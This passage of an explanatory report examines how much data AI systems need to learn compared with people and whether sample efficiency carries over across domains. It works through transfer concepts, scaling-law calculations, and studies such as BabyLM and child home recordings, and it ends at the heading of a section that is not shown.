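# Sample efficiency of AI systems and whether it generalises across domains

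## What is sample efficiency, and what would it mean for it to generalise?

Sample efficiency measures how much data a learner needs to become competent at a task. Someone who plays passable chess after fifty games is more sample-efficient at chess than a program that needs fifty thousand. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers it as one definition of intelligence, describing it as how much a learner must see of a domain before it can work there fluently. By most counts, AI systems need far more data than people do. A separate question is whether sample efficiency generalises, meaning that a system that learned one kind of work from little data, such as software research, would also learn unrelated work from little data.

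Many forecasts of rapid automation depend on whether sample efficiency generalises across domains, because they assume that AI companies will automate AI research first and most other work soon after. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, describes this sequence in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It begins with a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more hardware. AI systems then learn thousands of specific kinds of work from data about each. If every job takes millions of recorded attempts to learn, collecting them could take years or decades. If a job takes only as much data as a human trainee sees, Davidson thinks a few months would be enough. The news site Transformer reports in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence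 race* that AI will probably need new paradigms to learn that efficiently.

### How present-day models learn

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with adjustable connections between them. Training adjusts the strengths of those connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are short pieces of text.

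Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. The resulting model does not yet behave like an assistant. Given a quiz question, for example, it may write another quiz question, because that is what usually comes next in its training text (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Fine-tuning changes the weights again by training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In-context learning uses examples in the prompt and does not change the weights. A bookkeeper might paste five correctly coded invoices into a prompt and ask the model to code a sixth, but the model loses whatever it picked up from those five when a new conversation starts.

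Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the training stage behind much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. The model attempts a task, and a program checks whether the answer matches or the code passes its tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) sets out the standard form, in which the reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. The model makes many complete attempts, called rollouts, at the same task, and training makes the successful ones more likely relative to the failures. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a terminal or a spreadsheet. It trains in an RL environment, which is a simulated workplace with tools and a grader.

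Two features of RLVR matter for counting data. First, a model may generate hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. At 500 rollouts each, 10,000 tasks amount to five million attempts. Second, RLVR depends on what the model can already do. If every rollout fails, every reward is zero, and there is no success to reinforce. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are scarcest in domains the model has never been exposed to. The number of tasks RLVR needs therefore depends partly on pretraining.

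Much office work also has no program that can check it. Developers have extended the technique to tasks that a second model grades against a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls these tasks "semi-verifiable".

### Fixing the task, the target and the prior

Written out, the sample requirement of a learner $L$ on a task $T$ at a target score $\theta$ is

$$n(L,T,\theta)=\min\{\,n : \text{expected score of } L \text{ on new cases of } T \text{ after } n \text{ examples} \ge \theta\,\}.$$

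A smaller $n$ means higher sample efficiency. The formula shows why calling a model "sample-efficient" means very little without further detail.

A measurement of sample efficiency applies to a specific task. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) discusses OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It played a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, so the 45,000 years is the amount of play it used to learn that version. Nobody knows how much it would have needed for the full game.

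The choice of target score can change which of two learners is more sample-efficient. Suppose one learner reaches 60% after 100 examples and 90% after 50,000, while another needs 1,000 and 5,000 examples. The first is more efficient for a target of 60% but less efficient for a target of 90%. Researchers often have to pick this threshold themselves. *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a game score of 400 and says that no standard threshold exists. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, adds that the choice affects what kind of ability is measured.

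The prior, meaning whatever the learner assumes before it sees the data, causes the most trouble. It may be built in or learned earlier. Chollet's complaint about AI testing is that developers can "buy" skill, either by building knowledge into a system or by feeding it unlimited data. A lookup table that stores past situations and copies the response to the nearest one could master any video game with enough recorded play, and it would hardly generalise at all. Chollet therefore defines a learner's prior for a task as

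$$P=\frac{H(S)-H(S\mid L_0)}{H(S)},$$

where $H(S)$ is the length of the shortest program $S$ that performs the task well enough, and $H(S\mid L_0)$ is the length of the shortest program that can produce $S$ when it may draw on the learner in its starting state. A value of 0 means that the learner starts with nothing relevant, and 1 that it already contains the solution. Nobody can compute these lengths for a real job, so this is a definition and not a measuring instrument. It does settle what belongs in the account. Chollet's measure of intelligence is, roughly, skill times the difficulty of generalising, divided by priors plus experience. On that measure, the bookkeeping manuals that a model read in pretraining count against it just as bookkeeping exercises do. An employer who wants to know how many examples to supply can ignore the manuals. Someone comparing the model with a human learner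 can't.

People also bring priors to learning. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever of the AI company SSI notes that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but that evolution may have supplied much of the vision driving needs. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, so Sutskever infers that people are better learners than AI systems. This inference accounts only for inherited priors, and a student who picks up programming quickly has also had years of language and arithmetic.

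Compute efficiency, by contrast, is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A training method that uses less computation on the same text improves compute efficiency without changing $n$.

### The trained model and the learning algorithm

Training involves a learning algorithm, which is the procedure that turns data into weights, and a trained model, which is the particular set of weights it produces. People tend to merge the two when they talk about "the AI", but Chollet's definitions separate them. In his terms, a procedure that trains networks to play games is an "intelligent system", and the network it outputs for one game is a "skill program".

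Davidson relies on the same distinction between a trained network and the algorithm that trains it. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but a single learning algorithm, AlphaZero, can produce a strong player of either game. The claim that AI "generalises badly" could therefore be true of the networks but false of the algorithm.

In-context learning slightly blurs the line between the model and the algorithm that trains it, because the trained model itself learns from the prompt while its weights stay frozen. Practice at programming could make a model better at learning from prompts in general. Whether to credit the model or the algorithm for that improvement is partly a matter of convention, but a workable test is to run the algorithm afresh on a model that never had the programming practice and measure how much of the improvement remains.

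### Skill transfer, data saving and method transfer

Sutskever asked Patel to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. When Sutskever asked which would have the better career, Patel picked the second, as most people probably would. Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. The second student's advantage could be either useful knowledge from elsewhere or a better way of learning, and these lead to different predictions about how well the student would learn the next subject.

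Suppose a pretrained system needs 10,000 practice tasks to reach 80% on unseen programming work, and its developers now want it to reach 80% on unseen accounting work. A copy of the same pretrained system without the programming practice starts at 20% on accounting and needs 8,000 accounting tasks to reach 80%. This copy is the baseline, and none of the claims below can be tested without it.

*Skill transfer* is better performance in a second domain after training in a first, without any training in the second. Researchers call transfer near when the new task closely resembles the old one and far when the two share little. If skills transfer, the programming-trained system scores above the 20% baseline on its first day of accounting. It might score 45%, because programming taught it to handle spreadsheets and check its own sums. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020)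 calls this gain in starting score, here 25 percentage points, the "jumpstart". We can't infer from the jumpstart alone how many accounting tasks the system still needs to train on.

*Data saving* is how many fewer examples a learner needs in the second domain because of earlier training in the first. Here the programming-trained system might reach 80% after 2,000 accounting tasks, a saving of 6,000. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of saving by pretraining models on ordinary text, fine-tuning them on the programming language Python, and working out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. For one small model that saw 300,000 characters of Python, the extra was about a thousand times that amount. The multiplier fell as the supply of Python grew. With plentiful Python, the saving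 was negative for the smallest models, which did worse than if they had skipped pretraining, an effect called ossification in the paper. The experiments covered only text prediction with Python as the target, and the researchers were unsure whether the pattern would hold under reinforcement learning.

More pretraining need not remove the requirement for data in the new domain. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits the error after fine-tuning with the formula

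$$\text{error}=(A\,p^{-\alpha}+G)\,f^{-\beta}+E,$$

where $p$ is the amount of pretraining data, $f$ the amount of fine-tuning data, $E$ the error that no amount of data removes, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to experiments. As $p$ grows without limit, the first term in the bracket vanishes and $G$, the "transfer gap", stays. If $G$ is large, only more data from the new domain will help.

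Whether transfer saves data also depends on whether the earlier training is counted. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* distinguishes "weak" transfer, which leaves that training out, from "strong" transfer, which includes it. In the invented case, the system needed 2,000 accounting tasks after learning programming, against 8,000 by the direct route, so it saved data in the weak sense. Adding the 10,000 programming tasks brings the total to 12,000, so there is no saving in the strong sense for anyone who wanted only an accountant.

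*Method transfer* means that a learning algorithm developed in one domain works well when developers train it afresh in another. Suppose researchers working only on programming find an algorithm that cuts the number of tasks needed there from 10,000 to 500, a factor of twenty. They then use it to train the untouched baseline system on accounting. If the method transfers in full, the system needs 400 accounting tasks instead of 8,000. No programming knowledge has to carry over, and the starting score is still 20% because the system hasn't practised anything yet.

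| Invented case | First score in accounting | Accounting tasks to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: no programming practice, old algorithm | 20% | 8,000 |
| Skill transfer only | 45% | 8,000 |
| Data saving only | 20% | 2,000 |
| Method transfer only | 20% | 400 |

As the "skill transfer only" row shows, a system can start higher without reaching the threshold sooner. The programming practice may have taught the easy part of accounting, which the baseline would have learned in its first few dozen tasks anyway, and left the slow part (tax rules, say) as slow to learn as before. The Atari experiments show data saving without skill transfer. Earlier training on another game never raised the starting score, but one mix of training processes cut the time to the threshold from 435 epochs to 319, while another raised it to 872.

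Method transfer can fail while both of the others succeed. An algorithm that learns quickly because it gets instant automatic tests would lose much of its advantage in accounting if mistakes surfaced only at the annual audit. No method can transfer to every possible task, either. Chollet cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Real jobs are a small, structured subset of those problems, so the theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm that learns all of them quickly, but any claim that a method generalises needs to state the range of tasks it covers.

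A single number can't distinguish between these claims. If a company announced that its best programming system had learned accounting from 400 tasks, the result might be due to earlier programming practice or to a better algorithm. Running the new algorithm on a system without that practice would help show which.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Accounting tasks differ from one another, which the example has ignored so far. Davidson's essay for Forethought distinguishes data quantity, quality and coverage, a breakdown he credits to Herbie Bradley. *Quantity* is the amount of data of kinds the developer already has. More Wikipedia text would increase it, as would more coding environments of the same difficulty. *Quality* is how well the data demonstrate a skill they already contain. Expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems raise it, and so does filtering out poor examples.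 *Coverage* is whether the data show the skill at all. Davidson's examples of missing coverage are operating factory machines, and the process of building a financial model in Excel when the existing data contain only finished models.

Better data can reduce the number of samples a model needs, which complicates any claim that sample efficiency has improved. A developer who replaces 8,000 sloppy accounting tasks with 3,000 excellent ones may need fewer tasks to reach the same performance, even though the model is no better at learning. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of what the field calls algorithmic progress might come from better data.

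Data coverage also limits what a system can learn. Reducing the number of tasks needed from 8,000 to 400 is a large gain for a company that has 400. But a company whose archive holds finished accounts, with no record of how anyone traced a missing payment, may have no usable example of that part of the job. Davidson expects AI companies to be in this position with most real-world work just after a software intelligence explosion. He also uses "sample efficiency" to mean both learning from few examples and applying what was learned to new situations, because weakness in either shows up wherever data are scarce. Grouping the two is reasonable when discussing bottlenecks, but they have different remedies. A system that learns from few examples still has to obtain them, while one with enough skill transfer could start work without any.

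## How much more data do AI systems need than people?

Patel estimates that the most advanced language models see close to a million times as much language as a person does. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* he assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. The multiplication holds up: 2,000 words an hour, 16 waking hours a day, for 18 years, is 210 million. He puts the training data of the most advanced models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. (He treats a word as one token. It is often slightly more, but that hardly matters at this scale.)

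The ratio depends on which part of that range one picks.

| Training tokens | Multiple of 200 million words |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| 40 trillion | 200,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

A million-fold gap therefore requires about 200 trillion tokens. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that argues against such comparisons, lists four open models trained on about 15 to 40 trillion tokens. By the same calculation, the gap for these models is 75,000-fold to 200,000-fold. The post puts the gap between a 12-year-old and a frontier model at "roughly four orders of magnitude", but its figures of 100 million words for the child and 15 to 40 trillion tokens for the models give more than five.

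These ratios also don't account for the level of ability being compared. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens has learned dozens of languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine, which is more than any adult knows. A model that only had to speak like a ten-year-old would need fewer tokens. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a smaller gap when children's language is the target. Children learn from less than 100 million words, while language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more and still do worse than people on many tests. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, quotes the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank, who says toddlers start producing sentences after 10 to 30 million words. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, would be "a nonsense generator" after 30 million.

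Patel's other main example is driving. A teenager learns in about 20 hours, which at an average of 30 miles an hour is 600 miles. The LessWrong post gives about 200 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 10 billion for Tesla's customers using its supervised system, or about 330,000 and 17 million times the teenager's distance.

Patel says the gap would still be at least three to four orders of magnitude if the teenager's 16 years of experience with the physical world were counted. Sixteen years of 16-hour days is about 93,000 hours. Tesla's mileage represents some 3,600 times as many hours, so his claim holds for Tesla. Waymo's represents only about 70 times as many, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Neither mileage shows how much data learning to drive requires, because cars that could already drive covered many of those miles.

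### Evolution and the size of the genome

A common objection is that counting only what people see in one lifetime is unfair, because they also inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. He says the genome is 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model takes up terabytes.

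His figure for the genome is generous. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, so it carries two bits. That makes 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's rough estimate for the frontier, takes up 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, about 13,000 times as much. Evolution can't have written the strengths of individual brain connections into the genome. Patel thinks it found good settings for learning and good loss functions, which measure the error a learner tries to reduce. He credits the emphasis on loss functions to an interview with Adam Marblestone.

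The size argument rules out inherited weights, but a short set of instructions can still produce a useful prior. Lee and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in an experiment that the LessWrong post describes. Before ordinary training, they trained a language model on patterns from neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a rule about their neighbours. The sequences contained no language, and each used a different random rule, so the model had to infer the rule to predict what came next. After about 160 million of these tokens, the model learned web text, mathematics or code 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model trained from scratch. It also beat a model first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text.

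So a small program gave the model a better start than ten times as much real text. The gain was still less than a factor of two, while the gap between AI systems and people is a factor of thousands. Evolution had much longer to produce good starting points than Lee and colleagues did, but nobody has measured how many tokens of training data its results replace.

Evidence from infants can't easily settle this either. Technology Networks' *Babies Can Categorize Objects in Their Brains Earlier Than Previously Thought* reports that researchers at Trinity College Dublin scanned the brains of 130 two-month-olds looking at pictures from 12 categories, such as cats and trees, and found that the babies' brain activity already differed between categories. This may reflect a strong prior, or what the babies had learned from two months of looking at things.

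### Sensory data

Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. Patel accepts that counting this would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If a childhood is worth 100 billion tokens, a model trained on 40 trillion still uses 400 times as much data.

When data is measured in bits, people can turn out to have received more than AI systems. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second per fibre and 16,000 waking hours, and concluded that a four-year-old has taken in about 57 times as much data as a large text corpus contains. According to the LessWrong post, this is too high, because measurements on guinea pig retinas suggest about 10 *bits* a second per fibre and the two eyes see mostly the same scene. With those corrections, a 12-year-old has received about $2.4\times10^{15}$ bits through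 the eyes. The post estimates that 40 trillion tokens of text contain about $1.6\times10^{14}$ bits of information, so the child has received 15 times as much.

A child therefore gets either a hundred-thousandth of a model's data or fifteen times as much, depending on the unit. Neither number is very useful alone. Most of what the eye receives each second is nearly identical to what it received the second before, and the post's correction removes only part of that redundancy.

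Blind people are better evidence. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to the post, recalls that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, though he hasn't double-checked the figure and says the way to calculate it is controversial. Yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as capable as everyone else except at tasks that directly involve the missing sense. If he is right about the 99%, a blind 12-year-old has received about 0.15 times the information in the text corpus, rather than 15 times. Byrnes also points out that frontier models train on images, which the post didn't include in its count of their training data.

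Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. This second point is weaker because he doesn't estimate how much signed language they see, and a child in a signing family may see a lot.

The argument from blindness shows that people don't need an enormous visual stream to become intelligent, but they may still need touch, movement and other people. A blind child who picks up a cup while someone says "cup" learns something that a text-only model has to infer from how the word is used. Sensory experience probably explains some of the gap between how many words people and models need, but the number of bits in that experience is a poor guide to how much of the gap it explains.

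### What people already know

The post's best argument concerns priors learned during life. A person trying a new video game already knows that things fall, that ladders are for climbing and that spikes hurt. Dubey and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, took this knowledge away. They made versions of a simple platform game that each hid one kind of cue:

- uniform blocks replaced meaningful objects such as keys and monsters;
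- extra blocks made it hard to tell which things were objects at all;
- background textures obscured which surfaces and ladders a player could use;
- things that worked the same way looked different;
- the whole game was on its side, so that gravity pulled in an unfamiliar direction.

Most of these changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers masked the main object-related cues together, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many reported that they resorted to memorising what had worked. An AI agent on a smaller, related game was largely unaffected by the removal of cues about meaning, objects and usable surfaces, because it had never used them. But it slowed down when similar things no longer looked alike.

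In that game, a few visual cues gave people at least a tenfold advantage. Their priors as a whole helped even more, because players of the hardest version still had their eyesight, their coordination and the expectation that objects continue to exist. The result also helps explain some of the most extreme comparisons. AlphaStar, a system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, had no concept of a building or an army when it started. According to the post, it learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and 13,300 years of play against itself, whereas a person can become competitive in well under a year.

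This objection doesn't apply to Patel's word count, which starts at birth and so includes the language that shaped an adult's priors. It is strongest against comparisons that count only practice, such as the 20 hours of driving.

Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with Waymo's entire training data is unfair, but thinks a fair comparison would still favour people. He imagines engineers giving a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then 30 hours in a real car. He argues that no existing algorithm would then drive competently, because if one did, somebody would have used it, as this would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

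The post's author accepts that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but not that this would have been easier. The resulting network might be too large for a car's computer, and the missing methods might need much more computation. The author guesses there is about a 60% chance that a vastly scaled-up version of an existing game-playing method, with around two years of varied driving experience, could drive as well as a person. Nobody has run this experiment. Byrnes has the stronger case on the narrower question of what today's algorithms can do, since the author concedes that none can yet learn to drive the way a teenager does. His inference that somebody would already have built such a system is weaker if suitable hardware was never available.

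### Would a larger model need less data?

Larger models learn more from each token, and the human brain is larger than any current model. The post estimates that the brain has about 150 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), compared with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If one synapse counts as one parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is 15 times larger than Mythos. Patel replies that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data requirement by only a factor of about ten, though he doesn't show the short calculation behind this figure.

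Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, usually called the Chinchilla paper, fitted a model's error in predicting text with the formula

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $E$ is the error that no amount of either removes, and the other letters are constants. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to $N\times D$. A developer with a fixed amount of computation gets the lowest error where a 1% increase in parameters would help exactly as much as a 1% increase in data:

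$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}}=b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

At this compute-optimal point, the parameter term $A/N^a$ equals $b/a$ times the data term, so the two together come to $(1+b/a)\,B/D^b$. If $N$ becomes infinite, the parameter term disappears. The model can then reach the same total error with a smaller amount of data $D'$, because the data term may grow to fill the space:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}}=\left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^{b}}
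\quad\Rightarrow\quad
\frac{D}{D'}=\left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}.$$

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $a=0.34$ and $b=0.28$, which gives an 8.5-fold saving in data. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found problems with that fit and re-estimated the constants at about 0.348 and 0.366, which gives a 7.1-fold saving. Patel's "factor of ~10" is slightly high, but his conclusion still holds. A model with 15 times the parameters, like the brain in the post's comparison, would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of four with either set of constants.

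The limit applies to compute-optimal models, but developers often train a smaller model on more data than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Such a model would benefit more from extra parameters. If its parameter term were three times its data term, infinite parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of 44 using the Besiroglu constants and about 140 using the older ones.

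Self-driving cars may be an extreme case. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory. The post says this can hold at most 32 billion parameters, several thousand times fewer than the brain's synapses. A network that small might need far more driving data than a larger one. This plausibly explains much of the gap in driving data, but the formula comes from text prediction, and nobody has shown that it applies to driving with similar constants.

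For language, the calculation leaves most of the gap unexplained. If models need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text as children, making the models larger would reduce that factor to roughly 100 to 1,400 at best. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. Byrnes agrees that the brain is not simply a huge language model. He points out that it keeps learning throughout life and plans with a model of the world, and that its circuits look nothing like the layers of a language model.

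Better use of existing text could close part of the remaining gap. The post cites evidence that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. It also describes a method by Yang and colleagues (2025), which trains a model to write new documents related to those in the corpus and adds them to the training data. On question answering, this method recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more real text would have brought. It is unknown whether gains like these would multiply together. Most of them require extra computation, which developers have had little reason to pay for while new text was cheap.

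### Training models on a child's share of words

Researchers can train a model on about as much language as a child gets and then test both, which avoids much of the trouble with dividing a model's total data by a person's. The BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to do this every year since 2023. Its main tracks allow 100 million or 10 million words of training text.

The models learn a surprising amount of grammar, but usually less than people. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed BabyLM entries and related studies and found that models trained on realistic amounts of child-like data generally fall below human level on tests of syntax. Most of these tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence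 a higher probability. This is easier than judging a sentence without seeing the alternative, which people can do.

Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report progress in the 10-million-word track. Some entries beat the baselines, which included the previous year's winning design. New architectures and training objectives helped most. Ordering the text from simple to complex was the most popular approach but not the most effective. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), a model that fills in hidden words, and adapts which words it hides during training, won on language-processing tasks in the smallest track. Bazin and colleagues note that its training data contained no speech addressed to children.

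The organisers also considered testing models through prompts alone, without fine-tuning them on each task, but concluded that it wouldn't work because in-context learning hardly emerges with so little training. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism behind it developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 25 to 50 times the larger BabyLM allowance. A child of five can learn the rules of a card game from one demonstration, but in-context learning, which makes today's models look quick to learn, seems to depend on having seen far more text than any child has.

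Another weak point is pragmatics, the use of context to work out a speaker's intention. In one study in *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop*, models trained on under 100 million tokens did better than those trained on under 10 million, but worse than children.

BabyLM isn't a perfectly matched comparison, and most of the mismatches favour the models. A child hears each sentence once, while the 2025 rules let a model go over its 100 million words up to ten times, and earlier rounds had no limit. The first organisers defended repetition by saying that people can revisit their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that they gave no evidence for this. Byrnes, writing about machine learning in general, adds that someone replaying a memory is mostly not taking in anything new, so replay in people replaces fresh data rather than adding to it. The models are at a disadvantage in lacking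 the sights and gestures that accompany speech. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a new track with Dutch and Chinese as well as English, which should show whether the findings depend on English.

### Recordings from children's homes

Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues at Princeton (2026) came closer to matching a child's experience in *The Richness of Experience*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They recorded families for 12 to 14 hours a day during a child's first 1,000 days, then trained a separate model on the speech each of eight children heard, between 6 and 27 million words per child. Each model started with random weights and received the speech in the order the child heard it.

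The model first learns to divide sound into short units, then to predict the next unit. The researchers count a word as learned once the model correctly predicts its sounds in at least 15 places. For the child they call Coral, the model learned 38 of 39 English speech sounds within about 15 months of simulated time. By 24 months it had learned nearly all of a standard list of 649 early words, at about the rate Coral did. Across the eight children, the models reached vocabulary milestones within 22 days of the corresponding child on average.

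The amount of speech strongly affected how many words the model learned. With 70% of Coral's daily recordings, it reached about 90% of its full score. With 30%, it learned only 80 of the 649 words by 24 months, and with 10% it learned none.

The model also needed about 25 to 30 passes through the recordings, which the researchers compare to the replay of memories during sleep. With only one to five passes, it performed poorly. So the model heard the same amount of speech as the child but processed it many times over, and nobody knows how many times a sleeping infant's brain does the same.

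The close match in timing is less impressive than it sounds. Raviv and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, the amount of replay and the frequency of updates separately for each child, which helped the models match the children's pace. The input was also cleaner than what a baby hears, because the researchers transcribed the recordings automatically and then generated noise-free speech from the transcripts. Finally, parents reported which words their child understood, whereas the model only had to predict a word's sound, which it could do without linking the word to what it refers to.

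An older study did test that connection. Researchers at New York University used 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, about 1% of his waking hours. They paired 600,000 video frames with 37,500 things people had said nearby, and the resulting model learned to match some words to objects, according to MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024). The two studies make it hard to argue that networks always need thousands of times more data than children. A child's own experience is enough for a network to learn to recognise speech sounds, common word forms and the names of some everyday objects. Neither study tested whether a model could hold a conversation.

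### Learning an unfamiliar game

Another way to compare AI systems with people is to give a trained model and a person the same new task. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. The score depends partly on how many actions a system uses compared with people, so a system that eventually finds the answer by chance scores lower than one that works out the rules quickly. The score is therefore a rough measure of sample efficiency, with actions as the samples.

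The LessWrong post uses two years of results on the ARC-AGI series to argue that trained models need less and less data to learn an unfamiliar abstract pattern, and that the amount is approaching what people need. One commenter objects that even these supposedly abstract puzzles depend on priors that people bring to them.

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't show that a model learns as efficiently as a person does from birth. The benchmark counts only the actions taken in the new game, not the trillions of tokens the model was trained on or any practice it had on similar puzzles. People also start with years of experience, but with far less text. A model could solve an unfamiliar puzzle in about as many actions as a person and still have needed 100,000 times as much language beforehand.

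### Which gaps survive a fair comparison?

The gap is smallest for narrow perceptual learning, where the Princeton models needed no more recorded speech than the children. If the LessWrong post's interpretation of the ARC-AGI results is correct, the gap is shrinking for abstract puzzles given to an already trained model. It remains large for learning a language well enough to use it. The BabyLM estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 times more data is more defensible here than Patel's estimate of a million times, because it compares people and AI systems on roughly the same ability. Sensory experience and inherited priors must account for some of the gap, but no experiment has shown how much.

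The data gap is hardest to measure for physical skills. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while AI systems still can't do complex, open-ended work with robots after millions of hours of demonstrations. The operator has a lifetime of experience using their hands, so the hours understate how much practice the skill took. But a ratio of AI to human data can't be calculated, because no AI system has reached the human's level of skill. *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, from the technology site DonanımHaber, reports a similar contrast in research on infant-like learning, where models trained on as much text as a child would encounter pick up syntax, but researchers haven't managed to repeat that success with understanding of the physical world.

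## How many examples does a trained model need to learn a new task?

A company that wants an AI system to do its bookkeeping starts with a model that somebody else has already trained on trillions of tokens. The company cares about how many bookkeeping examples it has to add, whether through a prompt, fine-tuning or RLVR.

The published numbers vary widely. One group of researchers doubled a model's mathematics score by training it on a single problem, while AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data about particular kinds of work. Much of the difference seems to come from how much of the task the model had already learned in pretraining.

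### Putting the material in the prompt

Putting examples in the prompt is the cheapest option because it requires no training, but a model can read only so much at once. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) gives the limit for Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model for programming, as 262,144 tokens. That is roughly 200,000 words, enough for a firm's accounting manual and a stack of worked invoices, but about a thousandth of the words that Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood.

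It is less clear how well a model can learn something truly new from so little text. Davidson's essay for Forethought points out that today's models learned the main techniques of AI research from millions of blog posts, tutorials and code files, and hardly at all from the papers that introduced them. If an AI system invented a technique and wrote it up, Davidson expects that the next model would learn much less from a handful of such papers in its training data. One possible remedy he lists is better in-context learning. But he doesn't measure any of this, and models may not have needed millions of documents to learn those techniques.

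A fair test of learning from the prompt needs material that the model can't have seen, such as an invented rulebook or a software library written after its training ended. The tester also has to ask the same questions without the material. Otherwise, abilities gained in pretraining are counted as learning from the prompt. The same problem affects the best-known results from fine-tuning and RLVR.

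### An early formula for fine-tuning

Hernandez and colleagues turned their 2021 measurements of data saving, described earlier, into a formula:

$$D_T=k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}.$$

Here $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D_T$ is the extra data that a model of the same size would need if trained from scratch. For models pretrained on ordinary text and fine-tuned on Python, the constants are $k=1.9\times10^4$, $\alpha=0.18$ and $\beta=0.38$.

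Take a model with 100 million parameters and a million characters of Python, or perhaps 30,000 lines:

$$D_T=1.9\times10^4\times(10^6)^{0.18}\times(10^8)^{0.38}\approx 2.5\times10^8.$$

Without pretraining, the model would need about 251 million characters to predict Python equally well, so pretraining cuts the requirement by a factor of about 250. Fine-tuning on ten times as much Python (10 million characters) raises the saving by only half, to about 380 million characters, because $\alpha$ is so small. The factor then falls to 39. Making the model ten times larger would multiply the saving by 2.4.

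The formula applies only when Python data is scarce, but within that range it gives how much data is saved at every dataset size. Most of the small-data results that attracted attention in 2025 compare test scores at only one or two dataset sizes.

### A thousand worked solutions

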